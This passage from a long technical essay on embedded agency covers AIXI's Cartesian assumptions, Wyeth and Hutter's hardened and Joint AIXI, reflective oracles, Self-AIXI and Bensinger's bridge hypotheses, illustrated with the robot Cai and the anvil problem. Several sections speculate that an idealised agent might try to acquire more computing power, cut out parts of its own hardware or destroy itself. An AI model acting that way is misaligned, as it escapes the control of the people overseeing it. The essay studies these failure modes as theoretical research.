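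But the most common single response, both in the whole sample (39%) and in 19 of the 24 countries, was that all six abilities had stopped. Bering's confused unbelievers were also fairly rare. About a quarter of the participants rejected an afterlife outright, and fewer than one in four of these said that any of the six abilities continued. A larger group was inconsistent in the opposite way, believing at least somewhat in life after death but saying that the grandmother had lost all six abilities.

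Half of the participants read that a doctor told Bill his grandmother was dead, and the other half read that a priest or other religious figure told him she was with God. The religious version made people about 10% more likely to say that an ability continued.

*Understanding Mortality and the Life of the Ancestors in Rural Madagascar* (Astuti and Harris, 2008) reports a similar effect among the Vezo, a fishing people whose children see a great deal of death. Toddlers play with small live fish until the fish stop moving, and their older siblings then explain that the fish are dead and ready to eat. Vezo seven-year-olds consistently said that both body and mind stop at death, while five-year-olds' answers showed no clear pattern. Adults were more likely than children to say that the dead go on knowing and remembering things, especially after hearing a story about the ancestors. If children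 started out believing that the mind survives death and lost that belief as they learned biology, the belief should have been less common among adults.

Shtulman (2022) concludes in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* that people have to learn dualism from their culture. Hodge (2008) doubts in *Descartes' Mistake* that most people learn it at all. Many cultures have buried their dead with food, guards and horses, which would be no use to a mind without a body, and the dead whom Odysseus meets in the underworld can drink blood.

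Other evidence suggests that people are often dualists. Chudek et al. (2014) asked Fijians to interpret an animation and found that those with more Western education gave fewer dualist interpretations, so dualism doesn't seem to be a Western import. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* points out that people rate knowledge as especially likely to survive the body but especially unlikely to show up in a brain scan or a replica of the body, as we would expect if they thought of knowledge as nonphysical.

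People evidently can think of the mind as separate from the body, and they do so more readily when thinking about love than about hunger, or when a priest is speaking. A Cartesian agent can't think of its own mind in any other way, so most people are poor examples of one. People who call the mind nonphysical also don't necessarily expect it to survive an anvil. The most popular view among the adults in *Conceptions about the mind-body problem and their relations to afterlife beliefs* was that the mind differs in kind from the brain but depends on it. A dualist with that view can still predict that crushing the brain will end all experience.

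### The same caution from different beliefs

People may not need correct beliefs about the mind to deal sensibly with death. Barrett and Behne (2005) found that by age four, both German children and Shuar children in Ecuador understood that dead animals can't act and that sleeping ones can. Barrett thinks evolution favored this ability because knowing whether an animal might suddenly bite saved lives, while knowing that a dead animal's mind had also ended would not have.

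People's caution about their own deaths may not show whether they are dualists. Someone who steps out from under a falling anvil may believe that the brain produces the mind, or may believe in an immortal soul and dislike being hurt. An observer would see the same behavior in both cases. To tell them apart, one would need a danger that is painless, that no inherited fear covers and that nobody has warned the person about. Ordinary life offers few clear examples, and people who encounter one may die before anyone can ask what they believed.

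So Hutter can reasonably say that believing in a soul is compatible with living a long time, at least for someone who feels pain and has neighbors who warn them of danger. He can't infer from this that AIXI would be safe with only its prior and its rewards. Nor can Bensinger use human caution as evidence that people are naturalized reasoners, since believers in the soul are cautious too. Wyeth wasn't convinced by Hutter's argument at first, and he still thinks AIXI would need some modifications and careful engineering to work as a physical machine.

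## Can a Cartesian agent learn from tampering that its choices depend on hardware?

When a surgeon stimulates someone's brain with electrodes, the person's behavior changes, and people can infer from this that thinking is a physical process. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would reach the same conclusion if engineers interfered with its computer. They couldn't settle the question until they noticed that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The definitions agree as long as the machine does what AIXI chooses, but differ once something makes it do otherwise.

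Wyeth calls this kind of interference "action corruption", meaning the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose. In his version of the video game analogy, AIXI plays in one room while a friend watches from another and sometimes hacks in to change its button presses. From AIXI's perspective, the hacking could be part of the game. Whether AIXI can learn to treat it that way depends on what it regards as its past actions.

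### Two ways to remember a corrupted action

Hutter's formula specifies what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could have produced. If an electrode forces an action that AIXI would never have chosen, the formula doesn't specify what AIXI does next.

The obvious way to extend AIXI is to have it accept the recorded actions as its own and plan the best continuation from there. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. That person learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves, and this AIXI likewise learns nothing about its own hardware from the bad actions in its record.

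The other version, which Wyeth and Hutter devised together, ignores the record of its actions and keeps only its percepts. At every step it works out again, from the beginning, what it would have chosen. If π is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, the recomputed actions are

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\,a^*_2e_2\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent recomputes its first action from an empty history, its second from the recomputed first action and the first percept, and so on until it reaches the current step and takes the action *a*\*. If the percepts show that the machine did something else at an earlier step, the agent can only attribute the mismatch to the world. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) named this version hardened AIXI, after the hardening that protects electronics from radiation. Redoing every past decision takes about *t* times as long at step *t*, but it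 doesn't make the agent harder to approximate in principle.

Suppose a robot on an assembly line can push a part left, which earns a reward of 1, or right, which earns 0. A camera shows which way its arm moved. The robot already knows the rewards and always chooses left, but engineers have fitted its computer with a device that reverses one action in ten at random. After 100 steps, the arm has gone left about 90 times and right about 10 times.

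| | Accepts its recorded actions | Recomputes its actions |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes itself to have chosen | Left 90 times, right 10 times | Left 100 times |
| What it concludes about the arm | It always obeys | It disobeys one time in ten |
| Reward it expects from choosing left | 1 | 0.9 |
| If offered a job that pays 0.95 per step | Stays where it is | Takes the new job |

The first robot has no reason to doubt its arm, because ten pushes to the right fully explain ten rewards of 0. It will keep expecting 1 and earning 0.9 however long it works there. Wyeth describes a more dangerous situation, suggested by the mathematician Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to "just behave properly".

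Wyeth thinks people are more like the second robot. They hear their own words and see their hands move, but these are percepts. Experiments suggest that researchers can predict some decisions before the person is aware of having made them, so people may reconstruct their choices afterward rather than store them at all. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

### What the theorem proves

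Wyeth proved an exact result about hardened AIXI. Let μ be the outside world, and let *f* be a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, depending on what the agent chose and what has happened so far. Now define a second world, μ*f*, with the interference built in. It takes the agent's choice, corrupts it according to *f*, passes the result to μ, and returns the percept. The theorem is

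$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})$$

The left side describes the real situation, in which hardened AIXI, written π with the subscript "off", makes choices in the world μ and the rule *f* corrupts them. The sum runs over every sequence *a′* of actions that the machine might have carried out. The right side describes an ordinary AIXI that nobody interferes with, in a world where corruption is one of the laws. By the theorem, both agents see any given string of percepts with the same probability.

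Suppose the agent on the assembly line chooses left three times and the camera shows left, left, right. The probability that the device leaves the first two choices alone and reverses the third is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. An untouched AIXI that made the same choices, in a world where arms move the opposite way one time in ten, would see those images with the same probability. Because percepts include rewards, the two agents also have the same expected reward.

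The proof is short because the recomputed actions depend only on the percepts, and summing over the possible corrupted actions gives the definition of μ*f*. It works for any deterministic policy. Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. That is a little strong, because the theorem guarantees only that hardened AIXI does as well as AIXI would in μ*f*, and AIXI with a bad prior can do badly even in an ordinary world.

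But the theorem does let the usual results about AIXI's learning apply to tampering. If the world and the interference are both computable, μ*f* is one of AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI's predictions then approach the truth along the path it actually takes, so the robot on the assembly line will learn that its arm fails to follow its commands one time in ten. No theorem yet covers what it will expect from kinds of interference it has never experienced.

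### From a magnet to an anvil

In Wyeth's argument about the anvil, engineers show the robot plenty of data about the outside world and tamper with its computer in harmless ways before it has powerful motors. Each time they tamper, its actions go wrong in ways that are predictable from the laws of physics. Hypotheses that combine physics with a short clause about how the computer controls the arm will therefore gain weight. The same physics implies that an anvil would crush the computer, so the robot should see a serious risk that its actions will be permanently corrupted, possibly with a reward of 0 forever. It will therefore strongly prefer to avoid dropping the anvil on its computer.

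As long as nothing had crushed the computer, the left wheel or the teapot, AIXI couldn't tell from its history which of them mattered. Harmless tampering would let it see that a magnet held to the computer makes the robot's arm go off course and that a magnet held to the teapot doesn't. It would also keep receiving percepts throughout the experiment, unlike in a power cut.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses needs a rule for feeding the agent's choices into the simulated world, as well as one for reading out percepts. A simple rule might set the voltage on the wire from the computer to the arm. Under that rule the chip makes no difference, so the arm would keep responding to the agent's choices even after an anvil had flattened the chip. The magnet is strong evidence against this rule, because the arm moves wrongly while the wire is intact. A rule that routes the choice through the chip fits better,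 and under it a crushed chip would pass nothing on. More tampering can move the entry point deeper into the hardware, but in every hypothesis the choice still comes in from outside at some point. Wyeth acknowledges that hardened AIXI can't literally believe that its choices depend on its brain, and that it only works out what physical events can do to those choices afterward.

Generalizing from the magnet to the anvil relies on a conjecture about the prior. A program could model the magnet correctly and still make an exception for anvils, and no harmless experiment would refute that program. The exception should take extra bits to specify, as with the dead camera wire, but nobody has worked out the odds for a realistic robot. Wyeth relies on a general expectation that AIXI will come to use any theory that people can state briefly and that predicts well.

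Even a correct prediction of permanent corruption deters the robot only if losing control would reduce its reward. The robot would expect 0.5 per step instead of 1 if the anvil left its arm on the assembly line pushing at random, and 0 if the arm hung still. But if the robot receives 0.5 per step whatever it does, losing control would not change its reward, so the prediction would not deter it. Tampering with its choices teaches hardened AIXI about losing control, but only indirectly about losing its sensors. Recomputing its actions leaves AIXI's rule for percepts unchanged, so it still needs the right program for reading the camera's wire to foresee that the camera will go dead.

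Wyeth raises the objection that AIXI might eventually decide that its choices never have any effect and that it is only a passive observer, since physical processes in the computer produce the action whether or not anyone interferes. He replies that physics is a poor guide to what AIXI will choose. AIXI's brain isn't in its own hypothesis space, so any physical model of it will sometimes get the choice wrong, while the recomputed action is, by assumption, exactly right. If the physical model gave each correct choice a probability of 99%, then after 500 undisturbed steps the hypothesis that choices matter would have gained a factor of about 150 over it. During surgery the physical model predicts better, so Wyeth concludes that this agent believes it has free will "exactly when it has free will."

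This reply is harder to apply to a machine that could be built. A computable agent runs on a chip that some program could simulate perfectly. If AIXI's hypothesis space contained that program, the program would predict the agent's choices as well as a hypothesis that recomputes them, and only their prior probabilities could favor one over the other.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's record of percepts is intact. If a cracked memory chip has lost half the record, a robot will recompute its past actions from the wrong history. Engineers could disconnect the chip for an hour, then restore it along with a recording of what the camera saw, and the robot would find an hour of actions it hadn't chosen. If nobody restores the record, the robot won't have the history it needs to notice those actions.

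Wyeth also says that hardened AIXI can learn about its own hardware only from interference with its actions. Seeing that computers exist, or even watching one run a program like its own, may not be enough for it to consider that it might be part of the universe. He isn't sure of this, and he can't think of a case in which it would do harm. He also thinks the agent can't do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer.

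A more practical difficulty is that a real machine would only approximate AIXI's choices, and a faster machine would approximate them better. After an upgrade, it might recompute its old choices, find better ones, and treat its earlier actions as corrupted. It could then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and try to get more. Wyeth thinks this is possible under some approximation schemes but couldn't prove it, because the approximations might not converge steadily. A commenter pointed out that the effects of damage are much easier to predict than those of improvement. A machine can estimate what it would do with half its memory, but not what a version ten times smarter would do, especially if that version went on to improve itself. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand and called this an open problem.

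### Predicting actions along with percepts

Hardened AIXI never predicts its own choices, because it computes them. A more direct way to address the dualism is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Hutter briefly suggested this in 2003, proposing to treat the agent's actions as random variables under a universal prior. More than twenty years later, he and Wyeth analyzed such an agent and called it Joint AIXI.

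In ordinary AIXI, each program receives the actions as input and has to predict only the percepts. In Joint AIXI, each program has to predict both the actions and the percepts, so the actions become evidence about the world. If two programs have predicted the percepts equally well, but one also predicted the last 20 left-or-right choices with certainty while the other gave each a probability of one half, the first program's weight grows by a factor of about a million relative to the second's. A program that models the effect of radiation on the robot's chip could gain weight in this way, because it explains a lapse in the robot's choices that programs in ordinary AIXI don't have to predict.

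But joint AIXI doesn't use this knowledge when it plans. Like ordinary AIXI, it assumes that it will take the best available action at every later step. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step outside a radioactive room. Inside, it would earn 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, but the radiation makes half of its actions wrong, so it would earn 0.5 per step on average. Joint AIXI may predict these errors accurately, but it plans as if it will always act correctly, so it expects to earn 1 per step and goes in.

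Joint AIXI's predictor can fail in a world that only echoes the agent's actions. In the proof, which Wyeth and Hutter adapted from earlier work on predicting selected bits of a sequence, an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the actions. It can choose them so that, infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct echo a probability at least a fixed margin below 1. The probability that Joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct echoes then falls toward zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because one of its programs copies the action it receives. If that program takes 10 bits, AIXI never assigns the run a probability below about one in a thousand.

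The adversary's sequence must be incomputable, but AIXI's own choices are incomputable too, so they might cause the same failure in Joint AIXI. Normalization repairs the predictor in deterministic worlds, but it may not help where the echo is noisy, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it helps in general. The assembly-line robot has a noisy echo if it keeps a record of its choices, since the arm echoes nine choices in ten.

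### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI has to predict an agent that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. MIRI's reflective oracles solve this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a program will print a 1 with a probability above 70%.

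A program can ask the oracle whether it will itself print a 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, with yes half of the time. The program then prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow either answer at that threshold.

A computer could approximate such an oracle with the search described in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The search builds the oracle in stages, each a finite table of approximate answers that a program can check for consistency. If no consistent table extends the current one, the search backs up and tries another. It backs up only finitely often at each stage, so every answer eventually settles, although no general test can determine when this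 has happened.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn the echo world even when it is noisy. Wyeth was a mentor for the project. The proof constructs a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts for the actions and applies the echo rule to the percepts. Because this hypothesis is in the predictor's hypothesis space, the predictor's total loss on the whole sequence can exceed the hypothesis's by only a limited amount. The two make the same forecasts for the actions, so the same limit applies to the echoes alone. For a deterministic echo, if the rule and the proof's fixed overhead total 100 bits, fewer than 3,500 of the predictor's forecasts are off by more than 0.1, even over an infinite lifetime and against an adversary. Kusum leaves open whether ordinary normalized Solomonoff induction can also learn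 noisy rules.

Reflective AIXI uses a reflective oracle but otherwise plans much as AIXI does. It still treats its own actions as inputs to the world, so it fails to account for corruption, just as ordinary AIXI does. Wyeth also notes that many reflective oracles exist, with no known reason to prefer one, so there is a family of reflective AIXIs.

Under Kusum's definitions, the oracle distributes all the missing probability among the possible next symbols, so an agent whose beliefs have this form has no semimeasure loss. It can expect endless black images after an anvil destroys its sensors, but it can't expect the images to end.

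### Trusting one's future self

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that uses predictions of its own behavior when it plans. It keeps one set of beliefs about the environment and another about its own policy. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will later act as it predicts. Its history contains many earlier choices made this way, so it can learn to expect that it will keep choosing this way.

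An agent like this can stay out of the radioactive room. If it has learned that half of its actions go wrong there, it expects to earn 0.5 inside and 0.6 outside. It predicts what the machine will do next from the record of what the machine actually did, so it doesn't need to recompute its past. Wyeth combined the same one-step planning with a reflective oracle and a single model of actions and percepts, and called the result self-reflective AIXI.

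The two remedies handle some kinds of corruption differently. If the engineers' device reverses every action, hardened AIXI learns to choose right, so the arm goes left and the robot earns 1. Self-reflective AIXI judges actions by what has followed them in the record, where left has always earned 1, so it chooses left, the arm goes right, and the robot earns 0. Wyeth considers choosing left fairly reasonable here, on the view that a decision theory should identify which action the agent wants, given that it has control. An engineer would probably still prefer hardened AIXI, because its robot earns 1.

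The doubt about its own future choices that keeps the robot out of the radioactive room can also make an agent miss a good outcome, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent on an island. It swims very well and would like to reach the next island, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. If staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0, an agent that gives itself only a 40% chance of choosing to swim will stay on the beach and never find out that it would have swum. Ordinary AIXI would jump because it assumes that it will carry out its plans.

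Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually behaves as well as AIXI, but only under extra assumptions. One is that the agent's own policy is among the policies it considers. They gave no example where this holds, though reflective oracles make it possible to construct one. Another assumption amounts, in Wyeth's view, to knowing in advance that the agent will swim. He offered a replacement theorem, under which an agent confident enough in its own future choices does nearly as well as possible. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

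*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second assumption by making the agent act at random some of the time. It proves that a version of Self-AIXI that explores this way eventually comes as close to optimal as its designers like, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about its own behavior. Random actions would get the swimmer into the water, but they would also make an agent pick up the anvil. An agent with two actions that acts at random on 1% of its steps takes the action it considers worse about once every 200 steps, whatever it has learned. The guarantee of near-optimal behavior does not protect the agent, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit also satisfies it.

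Self-AIXI can therefore foresee that it will act badly in certain places, so it comes closer than reflective AIXI to foreseeing the effects of an anvil. But it represents damage as a change in its behavior. Its beliefs about percepts have the same form as AIXI's and do not identify the camera as the source of its images.

### Agents inside universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, November 2025) goes further than Self-AIXI by replacing the two sets of beliefs with one. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent can then use its actions as evidence about its surroundings, and its surroundings as evidence about itself.

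The paper classifies Self-AIXI as an agent that still stands apart from its environment, because it keeps the two sets of beliefs separate. Wyeth thinks the separation matters less than it seems. He argues that, with reflective oracles, separate and joint beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them is only an initial bias that enough experience can correct. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior over universes gives some combinations of agent and environment more weight than separate priors would, by factors with no upper limit. Both results can hold, because Wyeth's concerns predictions of whole histories and theirs concerns the starting weights of particular universes. The starting weights matter most when an agent has little time to learn or gets only one chance.

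The theory favors universes in which the agent and something in its surroundings share parts of a program, because a shared part needs to be described only once. This bears on Bensinger's complaint that AIXI couldn't apply what it learned about a physical twin to itself. An embedded agent that meets its twin can find a universe with a short description in which the same program runs both machines, and can expect the two to behave alike in similar situations. The paper uses this to explain how copies of an agent might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. A robot that watched a solvent ruin its twin might reason in a similar way, but the theory doesn't cover that case.

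What the agent expects also depends on how it plans. The paper's ideal agent replaces its predictions of its own actions with the best policy it can find, so it assumes, as Joint AIXI does, that it will keep control. The more practical versions plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own actions after that. Such an agent could expect its actions to become garbage some time after an anvil landed, if it had come to favor a universe in which that happens.

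Letting actions count as evidence can also make a false belief harder to correct. AIXI with a dogmatic prior believes that leaving a certain policy will lead to punishment. An embedded agent can believe that leaving the policy is a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Since it never leaves, it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such beliefs can make any deterministic policy look best to the agent, including one that avoids anvils or one that drops them.

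The class of universes includes some in which an anvil lands and the actions or the percepts then stop. But each universe specifies only a sequence of actions and percepts, and need not identify the physical object that produces either. The paper's account of what a theory of embedded intelligence should achieve also leaves aside the possibility that the environment modifies an agent's policy, although an electrode and an anvil can both do that.

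## How can a naturalized reasoner predict the end of its own perceptions?

To expect its percepts to stop when an anvil lands on a certain computer, an agent needs some belief connecting the percepts to that computer. Bensinger wanted every hypothesis to include this connection explicitly. Each hypothesis would then consist of a physical world and a bridge linking that world to the agent's percepts, and evidence could count for or against either part.

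He explained the idea with Cai, an imaginary robot in a world of tiles. Cai first appears in Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), which he based on ideas Yudkowsky had set out in a Facebook discussion.

### Cai and the colors

Cai sees four patches of color at a time and has to predict the next four. It guesses that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid in which every tile is white, black or gray, and that each patch shows one of its four neighbors. So far it has seen this:

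| Reading | Tile below | Tile to the left | Tile above | Tile to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

The simplest bridge matches each shade with one color, so that black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta. Under this bridge, the tile above Cai turned from white to black and back again, and Cai needs fairly complicated laws of physics, with several exceptions, to explain this. Cai could instead suppose that gray tiles look magenta everywhere except directly above it, where they look cyan. Then the tile above was gray in the third reading, and Cai needs only one law, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. Both explanations fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different future colors.

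Cai therefore can't work out what its world is like without also assuming something about how that world looks to it. It can go wrong by making this bridge too complicated or too simple. If Cai didn't penalize complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot and that each atom of the apricot has its own bridge to some elaborate experience. If Cai accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states.

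Marking itself on its map as one black tile doesn't make Cai a naturalized reasoner, because a single tile is far too simple to do Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, or the grid contains much finer detail than Cai thinks.

### Two versions of Cai under the same anvil

In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger enlarges the robot, Cai, to a three-by-three block in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid. Smaller patterns inside the tiles carry out its reasoning. The middle tile on its left side is a sensor, and a motor is on its right. Cartesian Cai treats the colors it perceives as part of a separate world that the grid can affect only along a few fixed paths, whereas naturalized Cai believes that its own tiles produce them.

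| Event | What Cartesian Cai can predict | What naturalized Cai can predict |
|---|---|---|
| An anvil smashes the sensor tile | The tile breaks, and some color comes next | The tile breaks, and the colors stop |
| A pill alters the tiles that store its memory | The tiles change, and some color comes next | It will reason from a false record |
| The motor fails | Its choices stop moving anything | Its choices stop moving anything, because they acted through that tile |

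Cartesian Cai copes best with the motor. It can notice that the world has stopped responding to its choices, and it could even foresee this if its hypothesis feeds the choices into the grid at the motor tile. The pill is harder. Cartesian Cai could predict which tiles the pill will turn from black to white, but like Alice it has no hypothesis about forgetting. Bensinger adds the case of a modification that would make Cai perceive its surroundings as smells, which Cartesian Cai can't consider either. (AIXI has a richer set of hypotheses than this toy robot, since some of its programs fall silent.)

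Naturalized Cai still distinguishes colors from tiles. TALE-SPIN, the program that produced a story in which gravity drowned, made too few such distinctions, and Bensinger suggests that an AI built similarly might try to calculate the angular momentum of the string 000110. Cartesian Cai makes the opposite mistake and never considers that its computation of 000110 might be the activity of certain tiles. A bridge lets Cai describe the string and the tiles in different terms and still believe that one depends on the other.

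### A prior over worlds and bridges

Bensinger left the mathematics open, but an obvious starting point is to score worlds and bridges by length, as Solomonoff did with programs. If a world *W* takes ℓ(*W*) bits to describe and a bridge *B* takes ℓ(*B*) bits, the pair starts with a weight of

$$P(W,B)\;\propto\;2^{-\ell(W)}\times 2^{-\ell(B)}$$

Each percept then shifts weight toward the pairs that predicted it. Cai's forecast is the weighted average of all the pairs' forecasts, including those that predict no percept will come. AIXI's fixed rule is the special case in which one bridge has a probability of 1, so no evidence can change it.

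Suppose the complicated laws for Cai's grid take 60 bits and their simple bridge takes 10, while the simple law takes 40 bits and its bridge, which has an exception for the tile above, takes 25. The totals are 70 and 65, so the simple law starts out ahead by 2^5, or 32 to 1. If the designers count each bit of a bridge double, the totals become 80 and 90, and the complicated laws lead by 1,024 to 1, even though the robot's data are the same.

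Bensinger worried about this himself. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), his follow-up to the essay about colors, he calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward" and warns that designers might penalize complexity in bridges too much or too little compared with complexity in physics. *Naturalized Induction*, an Alignment Forum entry on the research problem, includes among its open questions how to choose a reasonable prior for bridges and how a reasoner should take its own existence into account.

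*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) argues that the foundations of physics should start from what an observer ought to expect to experience next, rather than from what is true of the world. This is closer to Solomonoff's starting point than to Bensinger's.

Designers could avoid the problem of priors by hard-coding one correct bridge, if they knew it. They would have to be certain how the robot's percepts arise from physics, because the robot would keep their rule even if it were wrong. A correct rule might also become false when someone replaced a part. Sometimes a robot could learn most of the bridge quite easily. If an AI found that each of its transistors always had either a positive or a negative voltage, it might only need to learn which voltage corresponded to a 1, which takes one bit of information.

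### Three tests with a dimmer

This example shows how Cai might come to expect an ending it has never seen. Suppose it considers just two bridges. Under the persistence bridge, Cai keeps seeing colors whatever happens to the sensor tile. Under the dependence bridge, the colors depend on the tile and end if something smashes it. Cai starts by giving the two bridges equal probability.

An engineer now dims the tile partway on three occasions, and Cai's colors fade each time. On the dependence bridge, the chance of this is 0.9 per test, because the dimmer sometimes sticks. On the persistence bridge it is 0.3, because the workshop lights sometimes happen to sink at the same moment. If the tests are independent, the odds in favor of dependence are

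$$\frac{1}{1}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{3}=27$$

to 1. Cai therefore gives a probability of 27/28, or about 96%, to its colors ending if the anvil smashes the tile, although nothing has ever smashed it. Cartesian Cai could watch the same three tests and learn that a dimmed tile goes with faded colors, but it would still expect a smashed tile to go with a color of some kind.

Cai can also learn from other machines. People discovered that the brain does their thinking, rather than cooling the blood as Aristotle thought, partly by opening the heads of others who resembled them and looking at the tissue under a microscope. Without opening their own skulls, they concluded that the same organ did their own thinking. If Cai believes that one bridge covers every robot of its make, then seeing two more robots stop naming colors when their sensors break would raise the odds to 243 to 1, because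 each case counts 3 to 1, like each dimmer test.

Introspection can also count as evidence. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* describes a hypothetical AI with an inner sense of how much memory it is using. From a high reading, the AI could infer that the world contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. A robot that felt its memory use drop whenever someone pulled out a certain card would therefore learn something about where its thoughts are stored.

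Once Cai accepts the dependence bridge, it can use its physics to predict which events would break the tile, and use the bridge to predict how a broken tile would affect the colors Cai perceives. It therefore doesn't need a list of dangers.

### The exception for oneself

If the anvil flattens only the sensor tile, the rest of Cai can register that the colors have stopped. But Cai can never check its belief about what happens if the anvil flattens the whole block, because no part of Cai would be left to register the result. Surviving near misses doesn't help, since survival can only make a danger look smaller.

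A commenter asked Bensinger whether a destructible agent would need a more complex bridge, with a part that the agent never verifies in practice. Bensinger thinks a bridge has to allow for there being no experience at all. But a bridge can allow for this and still make an exception for one robot. It could imply, for example, that crushing ends the perceptions of every machine of Cai's make except Cai.

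The dimmer tests can't rule out such an exception. Suppose Cai adds an exception bridge to its list, under which Cai's colors follow the tile through any amount of dimming but survive the tile's destruction. This bridge predicts the three tests exactly as well as the dependence bridge. If all three bridges start with a probability of one third, then after the tests dependence and the exception each have 49%, and persistence has 2%. Dependence reached 96% earlier because Cai's list didn't include the exception. If the exception instead starts with a thousandth of the probability of dependence, dependence ends up at 96% again.

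Unplugging the tile would give Cai evidence against a similar exception for the sensor. When the whole robot would be destroyed, only the prior can keep the exception's probability low. There is a decent argument that it will, because a hypothesis in which Cai's colors outlast its tiles needs an extra clause exempting one robot from the usual rule, and the prior should give it less weight for that. A similar argument suggests that AIXI would expect a dead signal from a crushed camera.

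How much complexity that clause adds depends on the language in which the designers write bridge hypotheses. If the language's basic vocabulary includes a soul attached to each robot, the hypothesis that perceptions end might be the one that needs an extra clause. Watching other robots wouldn't correct this, because a crushed robot falls silent whether its perceptions have ended or it has only lost the means to report them. So a naturalized reasoner's predictions about its own end depend on its prior, just as AIXI's do. Its designers can at least state that they want the prior to apply the same rule to this robot as to all similar robots unless there is evidence of a difference.

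### Does AIXI already have a bridge?

Under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, one commenter anticipated Cyan's argument about the camera's wire and concluded that AIXI gets bridges for free. Let *S*(*t*) be the state of the universe at time *t*, and let *f* be a function that finds the machine running AIXI and returns its input. A program that computes

$$\text{percept at time } t=f(S(t))$$

contains a world, *S*, and a bridge, *f*. AIXI can compare different versions of *f* by their length and their success, which is most of what Bensinger wanted. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with everything in the comment except its closing remark, that AIXI would behave eerily like people.

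The rest of the comment, however, suggests that AIXI might still destroy itself. If *f* has no value once the machine is gone, AIXI has to fall back on other programs, and its actions will depend on the rewards it expects from them. The commenter pointed out that an agent with a history of low rewards might expect an improvement. If it has been getting 0.1 per step and its fallback programs predict 0.5, it has a reason to drop an anvil on itself.

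The commenter also considered sensors that never make a mistake. A robot has less reason to include a sensor in its explanation of the readings when the sensor is more accurate. If a robot's thermometer has always been exactly right, the simplest *f* may ignore the thermometer and return the temperature of the room. This program predicts every reading perfectly, but it also predicts that the readings will continue after the anvil has smashed the thermometer, since the room will still have a temperature.

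Bridge hypotheses don't automatically prevent this, because "Cai perceives the temperature of the room" is also a short bridge. They help only if the prior favors bridges that end at a physical system doing the reasoning, so that the temperature can reach Cai only through a tile. A designer can build that preference into a framework that treats bridges as a separate kind of hypothesis. AIXI instead combines the world and the readout in one program, and its only preference is for short programs.

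The function *f* also covers only the agent's inputs. Naturalized Cai can have bridges for its memories, goals and decisions, whereas AIXI's programs take its actions as given. Another commenter argued that if AIXI studied its own circuits, it would recognize that the parts that relay its actions and rewards are important. But the parts that compute the actions would seem to have no purpose, since in AIXI's model the actions arrive from outside. Because those parts produce heat and noise and draw power from the same supply as the parts it needs, AIXI would carefully cut them out, the commenter wrote, rather than drop an anvil on the machine.

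Someone answered that no program can predict its own output before computing it, so every agent has to treat part of itself as a black box, and a prudent one will leave that part alone. This seems right but incomplete because, as the first commenter replied, the agent has to know which part to leave alone. It also has to know what counts as interfering with that part. Moving the robot across the room, for example, is harmless in our universe but might not be in another.

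V_V, the commenter who compared the anvil to a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, doubted that the distinction between Cartesian and naturalized agents was fundamental. V_V argued that if an agent needs a model of itself to explain its observations, a smart enough agent will learn one. This is a fair point about the camera and its wire, and AIXI could use the dimmer tests to learn much of what Cai learns. The argument is less convincing for the parts that compute the agent's choices, because a program that receives the choices as input is not rated higher for explaining where they come from.

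### Which machine is Cai?

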